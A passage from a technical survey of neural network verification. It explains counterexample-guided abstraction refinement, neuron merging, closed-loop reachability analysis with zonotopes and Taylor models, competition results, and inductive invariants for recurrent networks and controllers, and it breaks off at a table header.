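The benefit of lookahead varied widely. On one benchmark, Marabou solved 47 queries with lookahead instead of 30. On several sets of digit classifiers, the number solved hardly changed, and in two comparisons it fell slightly. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved only two more queries across six image networks, but it was 15% to 24% faster on average on the proofs that needed branch and bound. The idea isn't unique to logical solvers, since mixed-integer solvers have long used a similar technique and the standard method in α,β-CROWN already looked one level ahead.

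Rankings also don't show how differently the tools behave on individual queries. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measures how much each verifier adds to a collection of others, and finds that the best ones complement each other and none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not. Someone who needs to prove a particular property can therefore benefit more from running several verifiers than from running only the winner.

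## Did counterexample-guided abstraction refinement transfer?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts from a simplified model of the system and adds detail only when a proof fails, whereas the verifiers described so far keep every neuron of the network. Researchers have built working versions of CEGAR for neural networks, but it is still less common there than in program verification.

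### The loop on a program

Suppose a program must never acquire a lock that it already holds:

```
repeat
    acquire the lock
    old := new
    if a request is waiting then
        release the lock
        new := new + 1
until new = old
release the lock
```

CEGAR first builds a model that can do everything the program can, and possibly more. Here the model could track only the predicate "the lock is held" and ignore the numbers. In this model the program can acquire the lock, find no request, go round the loop and acquire the lock again, which violates the property.

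CEGAR next tests this counterexample on the real program. If no request is waiting, new still equals old, so the loop ends and the second acquisition never happens. The counterexample is spurious, meaning that only the model allows it. CEGAR rules it out by adding the predicate "new = old". In the refined model, the loop repeats only after the program has released the lock, so the proof succeeds. The proof needs only two true-or-false facts, however large the numbers grow and whatever else the program does with a request.

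Urban and Miné note that the refinement does not always terminate. A program with unbounded numbers can keep producing spurious counterexamples that each need a new predicate.

### The first neural network

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to a network with six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. In their survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), Leofante, Narodytska, Pulina and Tacchella count this as the first automated verification of a neural network.

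Pulina and Tacchella applied counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of the arm's six joints. All 141 training examples had the tip within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the network should never predict a position outside that range. They enclosed the sigmoid curve used by its neurons in a row of boxes of width p, and a solver looked for a counterexample in this approximate version of the network. If the solver found one that the real network did not reproduce, the tool divided p by 1.1 to narrow the boxes and tried again.

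The tool found real counterexamples for every limit it tried up to 0.55 metres. It proved a limit of 0.575 metres after 11 rounds, in about six seconds. Starting with a coarse model was important because finer models took much longer to solve. For a limit of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

A spurious counterexample made all the boxes narrower, regardless of where the error was. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided. They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network in each round, which let them prove a limit of 0.45 metres. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) objects that a program could enforce any such limit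 by clipping the output.

### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output is at most c, so is the original's. Adding a few neurons reduces many other properties to the form "output at most c".

Merging two neurons safely requires knowing how each affects the output. Elboher and colleagues call a neuron "inc" if raising its value raises the output, and "dec" if lowering its value does. They also separate neurons with only positive outgoing weights from those with only negative ones. A trained neuron often fits none of these classes, so they first replace it with up to four copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights and takes over some of the outgoing ones. The outputs do not change, but the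 network can become four times as large.

Two neurons of the same class and layer can then merge. For inc neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original incoming weights, and each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original outgoing weights. For dec neurons, each incoming weight is the smaller of the two instead. The merged inc neuron's output is at least as large as either original's, provided the layer's inputs are not negative. ReLU guarantees this everywhere except at the network's inputs.

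The small network has an input x between −1 and 1, so it needs a shift. With u = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2,

N = ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(1 − u)

Both neurons are inc and have positive outgoing weights. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1, and the merged neuron takes the larger, 1. The constants −1 and 1 are treated as weights on an input fixed at 1, so they also merge to 1. The outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is 2·ReLU(u + 1).

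| u | Real output | Output after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |

For the property "output at most 1.5", a verifier might return the counterexample u = 2, where the merged network outputs 6. The original network outputs 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The only possible refinement is to undo the merge, which restores the original network, so the effort spent on the merged network is wasted.

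Without the shift, merging would be unsound. It would give 2·ReLU(x), which is 0 for every x between −1 and 0, although the real output reaches 1 at x = −1.

In a larger network, the counterexample helps decide which neuron to separate. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the change it made to the neuron's value at the counterexample. They separate the neuron with the largest product. In their example, three neurons with two inputs have merged into one with weights 4 and −1. The spurious counterexample is (1, 0), where the merged neuron's value is 4.

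| Original neuron | Incoming weights | Value at (1, 0) | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and −2 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 4 and −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 2 and −3 | 2 | 4 |

The first neuron becomes separate again, while the other two stay merged. Unlike refinement with predicates, this process must end, because after finitely many steps no merged neurons remain.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou and compared it with plain Marabou on two sets of ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The original networks have 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs.

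| | Two safety properties, 90 queries | Local robustness, 900 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time of plain Marabou, in seconds | 63,671 | 15.07 |
| Median time with merging, in seconds | 1,045 | 0.026 |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 385 | 104.4 |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. On robustness, merging was usually far faster, but it left 88 more queries unsolved. Elboher and colleagues conclude that networks often contain many neurons that are unnecessary for a proof. The robustness results support this, since the final networks were about a third of the original size. For the safety properties, the final networks were larger than the originals on average, because the copying step had enlarged them. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons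 remained merged.

### Why merging remained a minority method

*DeepAbstract* (2020) notes that abstraction is a classic way to scale up verification, but that only a handful of works had applied it to neural networks. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, still describe the leading complete verifiers as keeping the network's structure and approximating its numerical values.

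Part of the explanation is that programs contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to any one property. The proof about the lock needs two facts and can ignore everything else. In a network, most neurons affect the output a little, so a model cannot leave them out. Each merge adds an error, which later layers can amplify. The classes also record only the direction of a neuron's effect, not which inputs activate it. The two neurons in the small network belong to the same class even though they are never active together, which is why merging them gives such a poor result.

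*DeepAbstract* addresses this weakness by grouping neurons that behave similarly on a set of sample inputs. It reports that larger networks allow a greater reduction, which suggests they contain more redundancy. If so, results on small networks such as ACAS Xu may understate how much merging can reduce larger ones.

Refinement also wastes work because the verifier starts again on a slightly larger network each time, and poor choices can make the whole series slower than the original query. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) carries information from one round to the next. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists when a merged inc neuron is active. After splitting that neuron in two, it can add the clause "at least one of the two is inactive". It can use this clause only where the searches before and after the split have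 made matching choices for the other neurons, including a fixed phase for every neuron in later layers.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, this reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102. The extra bookkeeping took about 82 seconds of the 885-second average running time. However, the comparison was with the earlier merging tool, not plain Marabou, so it does not show that merging is now the better choice overall.

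Researchers have since used merging for other purposes. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to compute provable explanations. Each explanation is a subset of the inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer even when the other inputs vary within a limit.

### Is branch and bound the same loop?

Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound already is, or should be, a form of CEGAR. The relaxation is the abstract model, and an input at which the relaxed network violates the property is the counterexample. If the real network satisfies the property at that input, the verifier splits a neuron, which refines the relaxation.

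The network for the larger of two inputs, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), fits this description well. With inputs between 0 and 1, its relaxation gives the upper bound

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

For the property "output at most 1.2", this bound fails at (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. The real output there is 1, so the counterexample is spurious. The neuron's input at this point is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.5 instead of 0, which accounts for the whole error. Splitting the neuron proves the property.

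Leofante and colleagues describe SMT solving as a similar process, in which the Boolean formula is the abstract model and each clause learned from an arithmetic contradiction refines it. On this broad view, nearly every complete verifier uses some version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

There are two good reasons to distinguish branch and bound from CEGAR. First, branch and bound does not produce a small model. Each split creates two problems that both contain the whole network, whereas CEGAR on a program can finish without examining most of the code. Second, as Li and colleagues themselves point out, the usual rules for choosing a neuron ignore the counterexample. A failed bound leads to a split but does not determine which neuron is split, so standard branch and bound is closer to Pulina and Tacchella's triggered refinement.

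Li and colleagues add the missing guidance to α,β-CROWN. Bound propagation already gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and the signs of its coefficients determine the corner of the input box where it is smallest. At that corner, the method measures the gap between each unstable neuron's upper linear bound and its true output, then multiplies that gap by the neuron's influence on the margin's lower bound. It ignores gaps at the neuron's lower linear bound because α,β-CROWN can reduce those by adjusting the slope.

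This can favour a neuron with a narrow input range. For example, a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 18 and equals 8 at the counterexample has a gap of 1, while a neuron whose input lies between −4 and 4 and equals 0 there has a gap of 2. If both have the same influence, the method splits the second.

The table compares this method with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much a split would improve the bound, and with FSB, which tries several splits before choosing one.

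| Network | Average branches, BaBSR | Average branches, guided | Average branches, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST | 911 | 996 | 651 |

The guided rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the queries for the wide network, but a few very long searches raised its average. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three.

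Li and colleagues also tested how much the counterexample contributes by measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. The counterexample therefore helps, but most of the improvement over BaBSR on the deep network does not depend on it.

### Proofs about a simplified network

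A proof certificate for a merged (abstract) network does not by itself cover the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, which Elboher and four colleagues presented in 2025, divides the proof into two parts. One shows that the abstract network has no counterexample, and Marabou can already produce certificates for this. The other shows that if the abstract network has no counterexample, neither does the original.

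For the second part, the paper merges neurons differently, using a method from the verification tool CORA. The method removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, three neurons have bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the next neuron receives an unknown constant in that range. Marabou can treat this constant as an extra input with known bounds.

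This method doesn't need classes or a shift of the inputs, but it works best when neurons hardly vary. In the small network, both neurons range from 0 to 1. Removing them gives an output range of 0 to 2, the same as interval analysis, so the property "output at most 1.5" remains unproved.

A program checks the second part by confirming that the remaining weights match the original network and recalculating the intervals. It can use exact arithmetic, and it does not have to decide which neurons to merge. The search for a suitable abstract network can use any fast verifier, because Marabou has to produce a certificate only after the search succeeds. According to the paper, the proofs should be smaller because abstract networks usually have fewer neurons, but it leaves the implementation and measurements to future work.

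## Did reachability analysis transfer?

The verifiers described so far examine a network that turns one input into one output. In a closed-loop system, each output also changes the next input. Engineers already used reachability analysis to show that such systems stay safe, and the procedure needed only one new step to handle a network. The difficult part is keeping the enclosure of reachable states from growing too large to prove safety.

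### The procedure without a network

Reachability tools commonly work on hybrid systems. A hybrid system, as *Verisig* defines it, has a finite number of modes, and in each mode its variables follow known differential equations. A thermostat has two modes, heating on and heating off, and the temperature follows a different equation in each. Conditions called guards, such as "below 18 degrees", determine when the system may change mode.

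No algorithm can always decide whether a nonlinear system reaches a given state, as Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, point out. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, for a limited time:

1. Start from the set of all states in which the system may begin.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through during one short time step.
3. Take the states possible at the end of that step as the new starting set, and repeat.

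If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the final time. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the enclosure may be too large, as in abstract interpretation. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the enclosure at some point in time to lie entirely inside the goal. The analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the backward method finds the states from which safety is guaranteed, while the forward method checks one chosen starting set.

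### Adding the network

The controller typically reads the state x of the plant, the physical system it controls, at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The network computes a control input u from x, and u stays constant until the next reading. In the usual procedure, described in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the tool handles each control period in two steps. It first encloses the network's outputs for the current set of states, then encloses the plant's motion under those outputs.

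*Verisig* instead turns the network itself into a hybrid system. For a neuron with input b, the curve

g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇᵗ)

starts at ½ when t = 0 and equals the sigmoid of b when t = 1. Its rate of change is b·g·(1 − g), so a tool for differential equations can compute the neuron's output by following this curve for one unit of artificial time. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, and an existing tool such as Flow\* can analyse it together with the plant.

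*Verisig*'s method reuses the classical tools unchanged, but the extra variables slow them down. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) compares published running times for a plant with three variables and a network with three hidden layers. *Verisig*'s method took 196 seconds, and the paper's own method took 2 seconds.

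### Why the output must stay linked to the input

Suppose a plant moves from x to x + u in each step, and its controller is the small network with different output weights:

u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

This equals −x/2, so every step halves the magnitude of x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and between −0.25 and 0.25 after two.

An interval analysis finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exact. But if the tool then discards the link between each x and its u, the tightest range it can compute for x + u is −1.5 to 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. In the second step, the range for u widens to ±0.75 and the enclosure grows to ±2.25.

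Zonotopes keep the link. With x = e₁ and the zonotopes for the two neurons from the section on abstract interpretation,

u = −½e₁ − ⅛e₂ + ⅛e₃

x + u = ½e₁ − ⅛e₂ + ⅛e₃

Part of e₁ cancels, and the new state lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The table gives the largest possible distance of x from zero.

| | Start | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
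| Link kept, with zonotopes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.056 |
| Link dropped | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 57.7 |

A better verifier for the network alone would not improve the last row, because the bounds on u are already exact for the states they are computed from. Wang and colleagues report that early combinations of interval analysis with tools for analyzing the plant had large errors because they ignored the interaction between the network and the plant.

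Boxes also lose the relations between state variables, which causes the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates every point in a plane by 45 degrees about the origin at each step. After one step, a square from −1 to 1 in both directions stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but computing each box from the previous one gives a box that reaches from −16 to 16.

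### What each kind of set preserves

Star sets, zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models differ in which relations they can express.

| Representation | A state is | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star set | a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, where the multiples satisfy linear inequalities | linear relations, exactly if the tool splits cases | the number of sets can multiply |
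| Zonotope | the same, but each multiple is only limited to between −1 and 1 | linear relations, approximately | cannot bend |
| Polynomial zonotope | as for a zonotope, plus products and powers of the multiples | curved relations | grows with every layer |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the error | dependence on the starting state | the error interval can grow quickly |

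*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses star sets. The plant's state and the control input share the same multiples, which preserves the link between them. In the example, splitting at x = 0 gives two exact stars, one for each sign of x, so later steps need no more splits. In a larger network, every unstable neuron can split a set in two at each control step. Kochdumper and colleagues note that early tools had to merge the resulting sets, which often made the enclosure much larger. NNV's exact method also requires a linear plant in discrete time. For nonlinear plants, NNV combines star sets with zonotopes from CORA, a general reachability tool.

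CORA itself now uses polynomial zonotopes for networks. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each neuron by a quadratic curve. For a ReLU with input between −1 and 1, the curve is (x + 1)²/4. The ReLU never rises above this curve or falls more than ¼ below it, so it fits in a curved strip ¼ thick. An ordinary zonotope uses a straight strip ½ thick. In the example, the curve reduces the enclosure after one step from ±0.75 to ±0.625.

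Taylor models go further in one respect, because they express the current state as a function of the starting state after any number of steps. Verisig 2.0, the successor to *Verisig*'s tool, passes them through the network layer by layer. This requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. POLAR can handle ReLU because it also uses Bernstein polynomials, which only need a continuous function. For ReLU between −1 and 1, the second-order Bernstein polynomial is again (x + 1)²/4.

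The other problem is that a Taylor model is no better than an interval once its error interval dominates the polynomial. POLAR delays this by storing the linear maps that act on an error and multiplying them together before it computes any interval. In the rotation example, eight rotations of 45 degrees multiply to a full turn, so the box would not grow.

Kochdumper and colleagues found their method much faster than its competitors on all but two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues later compared POLAR-Express with six other tools, including CORA, and found POLAR-Express the fastest and most precise. Since each group reports that its own tool won, a joint competition is a better guide to how the tools compare.

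### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category for neural network controllers, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN by combining its linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant. CORA and JuliaReach also took part in the category for nonlinear systems, which has its own *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026).

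The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the time limits range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The table shows selected results, with a dash where the report lists none.

| Task | State variables | Time limit | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
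| Unicycle: reach a goal | 4 | 10 s | proved | proved | – | proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | proved | – | proved |
| Airplane: stay within limits | 12 | 2 s | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold a height | 12 | 5 s | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 6 s | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
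| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

No tool solved the docking and CartPole benchmarks as stated. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's enclosure of the states themselves grew out of control while the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach did prove the docking property after halving the range of starting velocities.

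CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 control steps, each of which can enlarge the enclosure of reachable states. CORA succeeded only after each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The tools analyzed only the simplified cases in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. They proved safety for some initial climb rates and found violations for others.

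The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states rather than single states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. Training can therefore make a proof much easier, as it can with interval bound propagation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes Trainify, a method that avoids analysing the network. Trainify divides the states into cells and trains a controller that takes the same action throughout each cell, so an ordinary model checker can verify the result.

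The 2026 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) listed five tools, including NNV. The verdicts hardly changed for the four tools that returned. The main improvement was JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum, for instance, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, made more progress on a discrete-time version of the 2025 benchmarks. Their tool, CLIPPER, combines the controller and plant from every time step into one graph and applies bound propagation with branch and bound to it. It can split the set of states at intermediate times as well as at the start. CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances and CORA solved 8, but neither solved the quadrotor or docking tasks. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, so it is subject to wrapping error, and CORA was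 faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks.

### What limits the guarantee

A successful analysis gives a guarantee up to a fixed time. The proof for the cruise controller covers only the first five seconds of braking. A guarantee without a time limit needs something like a loop invariant, which a later section discusses.

Splitting the starting set and using polynomials both take more computation as the number of state variables grows. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. A general cubic polynomial has 10 terms in two variables but 455 in twelve. The networks are also much smaller than those verifiers can handle when checking a network alone, partly because a tool has to enclose the network's outputs again at every control step, tightly enough for the next step's result to be useful.

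The proof also depends on the model of the plant, and small changes to the model can change the result. Tran and colleagues proved a cruise controller safe for a linear model in which the car ahead starts at 29 to 30 metres per second. The controller, which they had trained with the linear model, became unsafe when they added a small friction term. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved the property for the single pendulum, but immrax found a violation because it models the controller as acting continuously rather than every 0.05 seconds.

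In a closed loop with a camera, the set of images the network might receive is hard to compute, and this has little to do with network size. Tran and colleagues report that NNV can analyse the robustness of image classifiers with over 100 million parameters, because the query specifies the set of images. In a closed loop, the tool must compute that set from the possible states of the plant. Wang and colleagues assume that formulas describe how the state determines the network's input, such as the distance between two vehicles. No comparable formula gives every image a camera might record at a given position, since the image also depends on light, weather and everything else in view. A box around one image does not solve this, because it contains many images that no camera would record and leaves out most of the images a camera could record. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the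 camera and its network with a contract that limits their error, which the section on verifying a network part by part covers.

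## What takes the place of the loop invariant?

Reachability analysis follows a system forward in time, so its guarantee ends where the analysis stops. An inductive invariant has no such limit, because it is enough to check a single step. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give the three conditions that it must meet:

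1. Every starting state satisfies the invariant.
2. If a state satisfies the invariant, so does every state that can come next.
3. Every state that satisfies the invariant is safe.

The controller from the previous section halves x at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. The invariant −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 includes every starting state and no unsafe ones, and one step takes any such x to a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so the system is always safe. Even a rough analysis of the step is enough to prove this, since the range of ±0.75 that zonotopes gave is still inside ±1.

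A condition can hold in every run and still fail the second test. Zhou and Tripakis use a counter that goes back to 0 after 3 and otherwise adds 1. Starting from 0, it never reaches 5, but "the count is not 5" isn't inductive, because 4 satisfies it but the next value, 5, does not. The stronger condition "the count is between 0 and 3" is inductive. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every system, so tools either search among conditions of a simple form or require the user to supply one.

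Verifying a feedforward network doesn't require a loop invariant, but verifying a network does require one when it reads a sequence, controls a system in a feedback loop, or generates text by repeatedly adding to its own output.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries some numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give an example with one hidden number h, which starts at 0 and is also the output:

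hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Each input is between −3 and 3, and the property is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

Unrolling makes five copies of the network, feeds h from each copy into the next, and gives the result to an ordinary verifier. The query grows with the number of steps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, 2025) timed an unrolling tool on a simulated lunar lander's controller, which had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The tool took about 23 seconds to check one step and more than two hours to check five, and did not finish six within 10,000 seconds.

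Jacoby and colleagues keep a single copy and give it two extra inputs, the previous hidden value m and the time t. An invariant limits m:

m ≤ 3(t − 1)

At t = 1 this requires m ≤ 0, which is true because h starts at 0. Two feedforward queries, whose size does not depend on the length of the sequence, complete the proof. In the first, the verifier assumes the invariant and shows that the new hidden value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the invariant for the next step. In the second, it assumes the invariant and t ≤ 5, and shows that the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15.

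Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for bounds of this form, a constant times t − 1. For a single hidden value, it can find the constant for an upper bound by binary search, raising it if the inductive step fails and lowering it if the invariant holds but doesn't prove the property. With several hidden values in a layer, each bound depends on the others, so the tool solves a mixed-integer program to choose all the constants together.

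On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 robustness queries, each covering 2 to 20 steps, on six networks of about 220 neurons. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds over all queries. The other 931 are undecided because the tool cannot distinguish a real violation from an invariant that is too weak.

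RnnVerify proved fewer properties of longer sequences. Its bounds grow with every step, whereas the hidden values of the trained networks usually did not grow much. A constant bound would avoid this and remove the time limit as well. Hosseini and colleagues have an example where one exists:

zₜ = ReLU(zₜ₋₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

Both inputs are between 0 and 1, and z starts at 0. Interval bounds allow z to reach 1, then 2, then 3. But ReLU(x₂ − x₁) never exceeds x₁ + x₂, so no step can raise z. Therefore, z = 0 is an inductive invariant for sequences of any length.

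### Learning an automaton from the network

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) look for a finite automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states, that behaves like the network. They treat the network as a black box that accepts or rejects strings of symbols. Dana Angluin's learning algorithm queries the network on chosen strings and proposes an automaton that gives the same answers. A model checker then compares the automaton with the specification.

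If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, the tool runs that string through the network. If the network accepts it too, the tool has found a real error. Otherwise the tool returns the string to the learning algorithm, which corrects the automaton. So far this procedure resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

When the automaton meets the specification, the tool must still show that the network accepts nothing the automaton rejects, but it checks this only by sampling random strings. With the settings in the experiments, "property satisfied" means 99.95% confidence that a string drawn from the tool's sampling distribution has less than a 0.05% chance of being forbidden but accepted by the network. Any errors the tool reports, however, are certain. RnnVerify's proofs cover every input, but when it fails to find a proof, the property may or may not hold.

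Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested 138 specifications on 30 networks that they had trained to imitate random automata:

| Method | Average time | Specifications with an error found | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 92 s | 122 | 111 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 |
| Check while learning | 21 s | 109 | 11 |

Random sampling found slightly more errors, but in much longer strings, which are less useful for explaining the errors. A learned automaton can also show that an error belongs to a family of related errors. One network wrongly accepted the string "abcee", and the automaton had a loop for "abce". The network turned out to accept "abce" repeated any number of times up to 100, followed by "e". Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such families for 81 of the 109 errors.

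### Later work on recurrent networks

No complete method can verify recurrent networks on strings of every length. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network with ReLU hidden neurons and a sigmoid output accepts at least one string. Such networks can simulate probabilistic automata, for which the same question is undecidable.

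One response is to analyze each step more precisely. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) addresses the relaxation errors that pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. The method splits the ranges of hidden neurons so that ReLU is exact in each case, but it does this only at the time steps that contribute most to the result.

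Another is to choose a network whose hidden state is easy to bound. State-space models such as Mamba are an alternative to transformers, and *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) describes their formal verification as largely unexplored. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use the fact that Mamba updates each hidden value by

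h ← a·h + u

where a is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose a = 0.9 and u is between −0.1 and 0.1. If h is between −1 and 1, the new value is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in either direction. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an inductive invariant for texts of any length, and finding it takes one division, 0.1/(1 − 0.9). In Mamba both a and u depend on the text, so the verifier first computes a range for each.

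Other recurrent designs do not allow this. Some layers rotate their state, which brings back the wrapping effect. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the state shrinks by about 15% per step while the box around it grows by 20%. Using discs instead of boxes solves that case. Boxes gave no proofs for LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs in which the hidden state also controls its own update, when the changed word was 128 or more words from the end of the text.

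Xie and Alanwar trained small models on film reviews and allowed an attacker to replace words with synonyms. They put copies of a neutral passage before each review, and one certificate had to cover any number of copies. Models trained in the ordinary way received no certificates under these changes. A simplified relative of the GRU, trained against the invariant, did best. It classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly and had certificates for 72.2%.

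These models have only two layers, and much of their stability comes from forgetting earlier input. When 4,096 neutral words followed a review, the hidden state showed no detectable trace of the review. The certificates cover repetitions of one known passage, but there were none for contexts that could be any arrangement of just eight different words.

### Dividing the check between two tools

In a closed loop, each step has two parts: the network chooses an action, and the plant responds. An SMT solver can reason about the plant but struggles with a large network. Network verifiers have the opposite difficulty, since many do not accept a plant whose equations add the network's input to its output, or whose response is partly unpredictable. Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the inductive step with an intermediate condition, which they call a bridge:

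invariant and network ⇒ bridge

bridge and plant ⇒ invariant at the next step

A network verifier handles the first line and an SMT solver the second.

Their counter shows what the bridge has to contain. Suppose a network now controls it. If the network's output a is 0 or more, the count s returns to 0, and otherwise it rises by 1. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. The invariant is 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. If the bridge mentions only the output, the most precise one available is "a is −1 or 1". This allows s = 3 together with a = −1, which takes the count to 4, so the SMT solver rejects the proof. The network never produces that combination, but the bridge does not record which output belongs to which state. A bridge over both works:

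(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1)

Zhou and Tripakis build such bridges automatically. On the controller that halves x, with the invariant −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, their method would begin by bounding the network's output u over the whole interval, which gives −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5. The SMT solver finds that x = 1 and u = 0.5 would lead to 1.5, outside the invariant. The method then splits the interval in the middle and tries again:

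| State x | Network output u | Next state x + u |
|---|---|---|
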